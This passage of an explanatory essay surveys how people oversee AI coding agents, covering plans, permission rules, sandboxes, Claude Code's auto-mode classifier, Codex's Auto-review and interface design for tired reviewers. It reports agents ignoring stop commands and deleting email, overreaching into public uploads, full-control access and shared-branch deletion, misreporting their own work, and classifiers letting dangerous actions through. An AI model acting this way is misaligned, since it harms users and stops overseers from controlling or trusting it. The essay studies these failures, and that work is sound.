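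Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. That is fair to the developers, but the first shortcut is a serious problem for planning as a form of control. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so approving it doesn't control what the agent actually changes unless somebody compares the plan with the diff. The Go feature shows a different weakness, because its author read every line, as the rule required, and still couldn't judge what the lines meant.

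### Does it matter who gives the directions?

A defender of this view needs to show that a person's guidance improves the result. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 20 experiments with 737 participants. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a language that describes images as code. An instructor looked at the target picture and the latest attempt and wrote directions in plain English, which OpenAI's model GPT-5 turned into code. A selector then decided whether the new picture or the previous one was closer to the target, and the chosen picture went on to the next round. This process ran for 15 rounds, and separate participants rated how closely the pictures resembled the targets.

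In the main comparison, people filled both roles in one set of 30 chains and GPT-5 filled both in another. The first pictures were about equally good. After that, the chains led by people improved and the chains led by GPT-5 got worse. Hu and colleagues also split the roles, with these average ratings for the last three rounds:

| Who gives directions | Who selects | Average similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
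| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. People wrote about 18 words per instruction, mostly about what to change, while GPT-5 wrote about 755, mostly describing the target. Limiting GPT-5's instructions to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, and neither did showing it the finished picture as well as the code. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave the directions and did the selecting, the pictures stayed about as good throughout and ended at 2.25.

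This is good evidence for keeping a person in charge of the direction, at least with the models of late 2025 and on a task where people judge the result by eye. The study doesn't support reading the code, because none of the participants needed to. They looked at pictures, much as a vibe coder looks at the preview. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set the direction and can often leave evaluation to AI. The selector's job was also easier than a code reviewer's, because faults are easier to see in a picture than in a refund rule.

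### Does review use up the time saved?

Critics object that an agent that writes code in minutes is little help if its user then spends hours planning and reading. A trial by Becker and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, supports their objection. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers thought the tools made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with them. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote.

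The trial can't show how much of the delay came from review, because the developers also spent time on prompts and discarded more than half of the code the AI suggested. They were also using tools that are now old, on large projects they knew very well, where an agent has the least to offer. Huang and colleagues also cite a more favourable result, in which 24 companies that adopted the agent in the code editor Cursor merged 39% more changes than before, relative to eight companies that didn't use Cursor, with no measurable rise in the number reversed. One of the 13 developers they observed had moved a program to a different framework in three days, and thought it would have taken two weeks by hand. He reviewed every change he made in his observed session, and said he didn't think anyone had found a bug from the move since. But the two weeks is one person's estimate, for a kind of job that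 agents do well.

Not every change needs the same amount of planning and review. Anthropic's rule is to skip the plan if you could describe the change in one sentence. The developers in the interviews read changes to old, interconnected systems closely but let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Planning can also reduce how much code the user has to read. When an agent fixes a fault, it may change other parts of the code too, so a careful reviewer has to read the whole change again. Correcting a misunderstanding in the plan takes one edited sentence, while correcting it in the code can take two or three full reviews.

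That reply is a stronger defense of planning than of reading every line. A careful reviewer can approve only as much code in a day as they can read, however fast the agents get, so unread changes pile up in a firm with many agents. Planners can accept that limit for code where a mistake would be serious. For the rest, they will probably have to rely on tests.

### The refund rule in writing

The teacher could have the agent interview her about refunds and then write down the answers in Kiro's pattern:

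1. WHEN a pupil cancels a single lesson at least 24 hours before it starts, THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the full price, including the card fee, to the card that paid.
2. WHEN a pupil asks to cancel a lesson less than 24 hours before it starts, THE SYSTEM SHALL warn that there is no refund before the pupil confirms.
3. WHEN a pupil cancels one lesson from a package at least 24 hours before it starts, THE SYSTEM SHALL return one lesson to the package and SHALL NOT refund any money.
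4. WHEN the teacher cancels a lesson at any time, THE SYSTEM SHALL refund a single lesson in full or return a package lesson to the package.
5. WHEN anyone cancels a lesson that is already cancelled, THE SYSTEM SHALL NOT refund it again.

Out of scope: refunds for a whole package. Done when: a test of each rule passes with the payment system in test mode.

Rule 3 prevents a refund of all ten lessons when a pupil cancels one. Rule 5 covers a pupil who presses the button twice, a case she might not have thought to try in a morning of testing. The rules will still have some gaps. On the last weekend in March, when British clocks go forward, 4 pm on Saturday is only 23 hours before a lesson at 4 pm on Sunday, so a pupil who cancels then would lose the refund under rule 1. If she wants to avoid a dispute with a parent over this, she can change the rule to "by the same time on the previous day".

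She is the best person to judge all five rules, but in Kiro's next document she would have to approve a database structure and a way of handling failed payments, which she has no basis for doing. She could approve it anyway, like the developer with the Go feature. It would be safer to have the agent build the refund rule as a separate task, so that the diff contains little else. She could then pay a programmer to read that diff and the refund part of the design before any parent's card is connected.

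## The case for automatic checks in place of permission prompts

The music teacher's five refund rules describe what the app must do, but they don't stop an agent from sending a real refund while it tests the app. Anthropic thinks people should set limits on what an agent may do and let software enforce them, instead of answering a permission prompt every few minutes. OpenAI has built its coding agent, Codex, in a similar way.

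### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. This removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email.

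Willison reposted her account and the screenshot. She told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept executing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Fortune (2026) reported that when another engineer asked whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, she admitted to the mistake. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes her as explaining that she "got overconfident" after the agent succeeded with the test inbox.

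Her first instruction and her attempts to stop the agent were all messages to a model, so they could work only if the model followed them. Instructions in a CLAUDE.md file have the same weakness. If the agent's email account had let it read and label emails but not delete them, losing her first instruction would have done no harm. A button that shut down the program would have worked regardless of how the model responded to her messages.

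### Rules, sandboxes and skipping the checks

The simplest enforced limit is a permission rule. An allow rule lets an action run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A programmer who allows every Git command but denies "git push", which uploads code to a shared server, can therefore be fairly sure that the deny rule will block that command.

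People also create rules by answering prompts. In Anthropic's example, the user can answer a request to run the project's tests with "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", a switch to auto mode, or "No". The second option saves an allow rule for that project. A rule for running tests is narrow, but many people write broader ones. By June 2026, about half of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which can do almost anything.

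Another weakness of rules is that they mostly match the wording of a command. A rule against reading a password file stops Claude's file tools and familiar commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. A sandbox also restricts the script, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every process a command starts. However, the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* covers only shell commands, not Claude's file tools or its connections to outside services.

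A sandbox also reduces the number of prompts, since an agent that can't reach anything important has less need to ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, while the other 720 would each have interrupted somebody. The sandbox probably prevented fewer than 9,280 prompts, because some of those actions would have been harmless file reads that need no prompt anyway.

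The most permissive modes skip nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends its version only for isolated machines without internet access, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Codex has a similar mode called Full Access, which also removes the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts make people less safe by driving them to Full Access or to very broad allow rules. They found a settings file with permanent approval for a command that starts another copy of Codex with the restrictions off.

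### One command on its way through auto mode

Auto mode, Claude Code's form of automated review, is for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts. Suppose the booking app is live and the teacher types, "clear out the old test bookings". The agent writes a Python command that would delete every booking dated before today, including real ones.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first checks her rules. A matching deny rule would block the command, and a matching ask rule would prompt her for approval. She has neither, but months ago she chose "don't ask again" for Python commands, which created an allow rule. In Manual mode, which asks before most actions, that rule would let the deletion run immediately. Claude Code suspends broad allow rules like this one when it enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves.

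Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except protected files such as its own settings. The deletion is neither, so it goes to the classifier, a second model that decides whether to block it. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

The classifier receives the teacher's messages, her CLAUDE.md file and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the agent's explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that tool results, such as web pages or files, could contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that the classifier can't distinguish a detail the agent looked up, such as a booking number, from one it made up.

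In the March version, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no that leaned towards blocking. If the answer was to block, it reasoned about the case before making a final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second check cut that to 0.4%.

The classifier has to check whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The teacher's request is just as vague, and deleting bookings is hard to undo, so the classifier should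 block the command.

The agent then receives the reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and looks for a safer route. It might list the bookings that look like tests and ask which ones to delete. The teacher can also approve a retry from a list of recently blocked actions or give permission in the chat, but that permission has to be specific. "You can delete bookings" would leave the block in place, while "delete the 14 bookings under the name Test Pupil from the live database" would probably clear it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the teacher approves the action in the prompt.

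The classifier also helps enforce limits that users state in the chat. If the teacher writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block any deployment until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that she has reviewed enough. But the classifier finds her restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove it, as it removed Yue's. Anthropic advises people who need a guarantee to add a deny rule.

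### Blocks that permission in the chat can't lift

Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user asks for them. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", and they include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Administrators can add hard denies. They can also put deny rules in settings that employees can't change, and Claude Code applies these before it runs the classifier. Organisations can add "soft denies" too, but Anthropic warns that a developer's own allow entry can override them, so they are unsuitable for blocking anything that must never happen. Administrators can also choose the starting mode, turn auto mode off or forbid the mode that skips the prompts.

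OpenAI similarly requires its own staff to keep Codex in a sandbox, which rules out Full Access. Its network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

In Codex's version of automated review, called Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers most of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and the rules stay the same.

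| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions the second model reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files, unless a rule already decides | Requests to leave the sandbox, and most others that would need the user's approval |
| What it sees | The user's messages, CLAUDE.md and most tool calls | A shortened record that includes the agent's visible messages and tool results; it can look up more |
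| After repeated blocks | Returns to permission prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| How the user can override a block | Approves a retry from a list, or names the exact action in the chat | Approves one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse |
| Who reviews by default | The classifier, in most interactive sessions | The user, unless they choose Auto-review |

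In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. OpenAI says Auto-review reduced stops roughly 200-fold overall. This saves users a lot of attention, but it doesn't show that the 713 approvals were right. To check the reviewer's accuracy, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on made-up cases of overreach, and it denied 90.3% of them.

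Tool results can help the reviewer interpret an unusual request, but they also expose it to any hostile text they contain. The two companies tested their reviewers on different cases, so there isn't enough evidence to say which design is safer.

### How auto mode became the default

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode as less risky than skipping permissions but still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a prompt inviting them to switch.

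Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude through Anthropic's API or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them.

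A later update, Claude Code 2.1.283, made auto mode the default for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. By 23 November, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described auto mode as the default on every plan. The main exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that auto mode blocked far more planted dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. It also described actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. A tired person might well approve either action, because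 each looks like a reasonable next step towards what the user wanted.

### What the checks still miss

A classifier makes mistakes that a deny rule doesn't. Anthropic tested the March version on 52 real cases of overreach, and it let 17% of them through. The quick check alone missed 6.6%, so the second check, which cleared many harmless actions that the first had flagged, also let more harmful ones through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

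Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and the classifier now runs on a newer model. But Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and no substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode is now the default for those people too. They can return to Manual mode with a keystroke, if they know that the mode has changed and why that matters.

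Defenders reply that very few people stay careful through hundreds of prompts, so automatic checks should be compared with a distracted reviewer or with none. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, largely agrees, and "absolutely" accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But he points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions. In adversarial tests that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review. Willison is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would mean relying more on the sandbox and less on the classifier.

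He seems right about the order of importance. A low miss rate is reassuring for one afternoon's work, but auto mode is also meant to let agents run unattended for hours, and the more actions they take, the more likely it is that a dangerous one gets through. In a sandbox without a network connection, network requests fail however many times the agent tries.

Users also find it hard to predict what a classifier will do. The same upload may pass or fail depending on whether the destination is public and on how the user worded a message an hour earlier. Trębacz and colleagues concede that Auto-review gives up predictability to judge context. Defenders can answer that a wrong block usually leads to only one retry, and that Claude Code will print its full list of rules on request. Fixed rules can surprise people as well. A rule that seems to let a download command reach only GitHub may not match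 if the agent puts an option before the address. Still, a user who tests a fixed rule once can expect the same result next time, unlike with a classifier.

### Limits for the booking app

On this view, the teacher should first limit what the agent can reach. While it builds the app, she gives it only the payment company's test key, which can't move real money. She keeps the live key on the server that runs the app, which the agent can't access. This protects her better than a network rule would, because the test and live systems may share a web address and differ only in the key.

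She then turns on the sandbox and limits the agent to the project folder and the sites it needs for installing components and testing payments. She adds a deny rule for the command that connects to the live database and an ask rule for the one that publishes the app. She would need help wording the rules, but an agent can draft them and a programmer can check them in a few minutes. She should back up the live database anyway, since a script might get around a rule based on the wording of a command.

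Auto mode can handle the rest. It will probably stop the agent from uploading pupils' names to a public site or deleting files that existed before it started. She shouldn't count on it to recognise a refund as dangerous, though, because its published list of blocked actions mostly concerns code, servers and passwords. The missing live key is what keeps the parents' money safe, but "Never send a real refund" still belongs in CLAUDE.md, where both the agent and the classifier will read it.

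None of this would catch the faulty rule that refunds all ten lessons when a pupil cancels one. Claude Code treats that rule as an ordinary edit to a file in the project folder, so it goes through without reaching the classifier. Once the app is live, it sends the refunds itself, using the key that the agent never had, so the limits on the agent no longer help. She would need a limit in the app or the payment account, such as holding any refund above the price of one lesson until she approves it. That would bring back a permission prompt, but she would see it only a few times a year and could judge it without reading code.

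## The case for designing around the overseer's attention

A prompt that holds large refunds protects the parents' money only if the teacher reads it. She might see one three times a year, on her phone between lessons, when she no longer remembers exactly how her package rule works. Supporters of the fourth view think oversight often fails at moments like this, because designers build interfaces around what the agent does and forget what a person can take in.

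Advocates of this approach agree with Anthropic that people stop reading frequent prompts, but they worry about the person who has to handle the cases automated review doesn't settle. When auto mode pauses after repeated blocks, the user has to judge a disputed action in a run they haven't been following. The operators Bainbridge described were in much the same position when an alarm summoned them.

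### How oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument starts with the number of jobs the user has. Suppose the music teacher wants a working booking page by Friday. While she waits, she has to grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its possible consequences, and her deadline gives her a reason to press "allow".

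The trace also grows faster than anyone can read it. It may not contain the answer to even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect what drove its actions.

So the user falls back on habit. Mitchell and colleagues draw on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow deliberation. People mostly make routine decisions the fast way, and they don't easily switch to deliberating partway through a task. Two biases add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an answer they saw before forming their own. A permission prompt encourages both, because the user sees the agent's proposal first and only has to say yes.

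The last premise is that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs, including vigilance, critical thinking and knowledge of the field. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signals such as user approval, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs would make the next round of oversight worse.

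These premises are not equally well supported. The first two describe how agents work today, and few people who use them would disagree. The point about habit is supported by decades of research on automation and by the shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, though Passi co-wrote that study too. The evidence that agents erode skill is newer and thinner, and some of it comes from blog and forum posts by people who found the work numbing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. But the case for redesigning interfaces doesn't depend on the last two claims, because a busy teacher in the habit of pressing "allow" can miss a bad refund even if her skills haven't eroded.

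European law already depends on people being able to do this job. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the requirement's start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but do little to address whether they realistically can.

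### Friction, rest and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues want designers to slow people down at a few chosen moments. An interface can prevent anchoring by having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Before a high-stakes approval, it can display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" It can also offer several options instead of a single one to accept or reject.

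People who favour designing around the overseer's attention would save it in three ways. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, software can check anything that needs no judgement, and written limits can specify in advance which actions need approval. People who favour sandboxes and automated review would probably accept all three measures.

Someone returning to a long run also has to work out what is going on, and more detail may not help. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which presents a graph display for overseeing vibe coding, argues for showing relevant information at the right time. It cites a study of code completion in which programmers made faster, better-targeted edits when the editor highlighted the code they would probably need to change. Highlighting based only on the model's probability for each piece of code did not have this effect. *When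 a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies a similar idea to approvals. Its screen contains the same facts as a chronological log, but links the requested action to earlier ones and organises them by their combined consequences.

Employers can also check whether a reviewer is still paying attention by planting a known error in the agent's output, or by looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A reviewer who missed a planted error would get a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to rate staff, and that such measures become less reliable once people aim for them. For example, a reviewer who knows that the firm times reviews can leave the page open without reading it.

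The remaining remedies are up to the organisation. It would train reviewers to tell fluent output from correct output and to notice when their own attention is slipping. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying job without AI, take enforced breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Several people would share a long run in shifts. Nobody would approve work they stood to gain from, and the organisation would drop targets that reward volume.

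Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these remedies from earlier research and added a few of their own, but they didn't test them on people overseeing agents or estimate their cost. Breaks, rotation and unaided practice take up hours the agent was supposed to save. A firm would probably adopt the full set only where a missed error is very expensive.

### Measuring how well people can work with an agent

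Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that research on coding agents has similarly neglected the user, because it mostly rewards agents for finishing harder tasks alone. They propose measuring four other qualities.

| Quality | What it means | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user and the agent understand the task in the same way | Similarity between the specification the user intended and the one the agent inferred |
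| Steerability | The agent brings important choices to the user and responds to corrections | Similarity between what the agent does after a correction and what the user wanted it to do |
| Verifiability | The user can tell whether the result is correct | Agreement between the user's verdict and the true one |
| Adaptability | The agent learns from earlier sessions | Performance after several sessions, minus performance at the start |

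Steerability depends on what Wang and colleagues call control points, where the work could reasonably go in more than one direction. One example is the choice between a refund and a credit for a cancelled lesson. A steerable agent would let the teacher make that choice but would name the database columns itself.

Verifiability differs from correctness, because an agent can get the refund rule wrong and still score well if its user can tell. It is defined as V = E[A(s, y)], where s is the user's verdict on a result, y is the true verdict, A measures their agreement and E takes the average over many results. Wang and colleagues suggest accuracy as one choice for A, but that would hide the problem that worries Mitchell and colleagues. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who approves everything without looking is also right 95% of the time. Testers would also need to report the share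 of faulty results that users caught.

Wang and colleagues want agents to present evidence in a form that suits the task, such as a rendered page for a website or a simulated timeline for home automation. Code is often a poor way to present that evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the agents' successful fixes were consistently longer than the reference fixes, which gives reviewers more to read.

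Wang and colleagues argue that even with better agents, somebody will still have to make the decisions that depend on taste or on information only one person has. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep designing around the overseer's attention as agents improve.

### Magentic-UI's controls

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that implements several of these ideas in its interface. Its agents can browse the web, run code and handle files. In one example, an employee asks the system to book a shuttle to work for the next day.

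The employee first gets a plan in plain sentences. They can edit it or ask for changes in a message, and the agents don't start until the employee accepts it. During the run, the employee can take over the agents' browser, pick a different seat and hand control back. The employee also enters the payment details and approves the booking. Meanwhile, a second session summarises new research papers, and a status marker in the sidebar shows when either session needs input. At the end, the employee can review the steps or ask follow-up questions to check that the agents booked the right shuttle.

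Magentic-UI decides when to request approval using labels that developers give to each type of action: always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so a second model checks whether each particular click needs approval. The agents can also ask the user for help, but they are instructed to try other ways of finishing the task first.

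Twelve people used the prototype for an hour, with three tasks running at once. Seven edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four supported requiring approval for high-risk actions such as payments. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing. One participant noticed that the agents weren't taking aquarium prices from the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

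That last case doesn't fit this view well, because the display worked and the person saw the problem. They may have let it go because they weren't really buying tickets, or because fixing it was too much trouble. Better displays can't do much about either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) later found that a redesigned trace made people faster at finding errors but not meaningfully more accurate.

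Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much occasional help adds, using a model to play the user. The simulated user had a human-written plan for each of 162 benchmark questions. With its help, the agents' success rate rose from 30% to 52%, although they asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user gave the final answer itself on 18% of the questions, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. The result shows that a well-informed helper is useful, but the experiment didn't test a distracted one.

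### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most studies of oversight last about an hour, which is too short to show what happens when the work becomes a chore. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on how it should have behaved.

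By the sixth week, tutors were calling the work "boring", "tiring" and "tedious". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the job of a tutor was to help students. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
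- a way to message students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback so far, which mainly told it to explain less and give less revealing hints

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them concentrate on the conversations they found most interesting. The sharing page gave them a sense of community and replaced private channels they had been using to swap anonymised excerpts. Ratings of mastery, which covers how well tutors understood their task and its effects, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one.

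Tutors still didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer had wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it affect students, so it changed the assistant only once and the interface had little effect to show. The tutors also still lacked an agreed standard. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but somebody has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision.

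The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and Faas and colleagues studied their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. Bored reviewers plausibly miss more errors, but this study can't show that. Its more useful lesson is that if reviewers can't affect the system or don't know what counts as a mistake, a firm should fix that before redesigning the screen.

### When people switch the friction off

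Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Many people already run Claude Code with nearly all its permission prompts turned off. A company that adds pauses for thought to its product might lose customers to one that doesn't.

Friction also doesn't always work, even when people tolerate it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In one-off decisions, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three measures designed to force more thought failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

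One answer is to interrupt the overseer less often and at better-chosen points. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents the successor to Magentic-UI. The new system still pauses for approval at critical points such as payments and logins. Microsoft adjusted when it pauses after seeing how people used an earlier model, so the new model no longer stops for useful work such as filling in forms. Microsoft gives no figures on whether people now read the remaining prompts more carefully.

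People welcome some interruptions. Five of Magentic-UI's twelve participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One wanted a restaurant search to begin by asking about budget and whether the user was vegan. Unlike a request to approve a shopping cart, which only delays the result, a question like that improves it. Designers could probably keep more interruptions if each one let users change something they cared about.

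Organisations can also impose controls that individual users can't switch off. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits keep working even when a reviewer's judgement has declined. These controls suit a bank with a team of reviewers, but someone working alone has nobody to impose them.

### A refund request worth reading

The teacher is better placed than the tutors because she sets the refund rule and can see its effects in her bank account. She mainly needs a good screen for when the app holds a refund.

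Suppose a parent cancels one lesson from a package of ten, two days ahead, and a bug makes the app calculate a refund for all ten at £30 each. An ordinary prompt would ask the teacher to approve £300. A better one would show her the pupil's name, the package, the cancelled lesson and her own rule for packages, then ask how much money should go back to the card. She types £0. The app shows its own figure of £300 only after she answers. Because the two figures differ, it doesn't send the refund and alerts her to a fault.

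The hold should also count earlier refunds. If it applies only to single refunds above the price of one lesson, a bug that sends the same parent £30 five times will never trigger it. A limit on each parent's monthly total would catch this, and the screen could then list all five payments together.

While the agent is still building the app, she can leave it running and have it save its questions until it has several. When she comes back, a made-up week of cancellations, with each refund amount next to the rule that applied, would be more useful to her than a log of four hundred tool calls. She could check it in a few minutes and also see how far the work had got.

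To stay in practice, she could take the payment company's statement once a term and work out a few refunds by hand before looking at what the app did. To check that she is still reading requests before approving them, the app could occasionally show her a fake refund request with the wrong amount, which would move no money if she approved it.

She has no one to rotate with, and she has a conflict of interest because she keeps the money when the app wrongly refuses a refund. The hold never appears in that case, since no money is leaving. The parents have a better reason to look for that mistake, so every cancellation email should state the amount refunded and the rule used to calculate it.

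## Can people say what they want before the agent starts?

The music teacher could write her refund rules before the agent wrote any code, because she has dealt with cancellations for years. She probably couldn't say whether pupils should pick lessons from a weekly calendar or a list of free times until she had tried both. People who favour planning think most software is like the refund rules, in that users know what they want or can work it out if asked, and that mistakes are easiest to fix before any code is written. People who judge software by what it does think users need to try a first version to find out what they want much more often than that, and that a long specification written beforehand is therefore partly guesswork.

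*Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start. They refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. This doesn't show whether they could have said more at the start. Some may be unable to, while others may just find it easier to type a vague sentence and see what happens.

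### Misunderstandings in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong between developers and agents in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and the developers had all chosen to publish their logs.

Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer pushed back in the chat, for example by correcting the agent or complaining, so they missed every mistake that the developer fixed without comment or never noticed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out 29,896 possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it removed those that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

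| What the agent did | Share of episodes | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received (73.68% of these episodes) |
| Misread what the user wanted | 26.95% | The request left a gap (44.10%) |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Unclear from the log (48.17%) |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Unclear from the log (49.50%) |
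| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Acted before it had gathered enough information (41.01%) |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Widened the scope of the task (66.99%) |

Malformed commands made up another 2.87%. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could involve several problems.

Gaps in the request are a common cause of misread intent. A short request often has several reasonable readings, and the agent tends to pick one and build it. In one session, a developer working on a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more memes as the visitor scrolled, and called this pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that there was no need to. The developer had apparently expected page buttons but hadn't mentioned them.

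Advocates of planning could argue from this example that one question at the start would have prevented the misunderstanding. Those who prefer trying things out could reply that the developer discovered it one message later, probably in less time than it takes to write a specification that covers page navigation.

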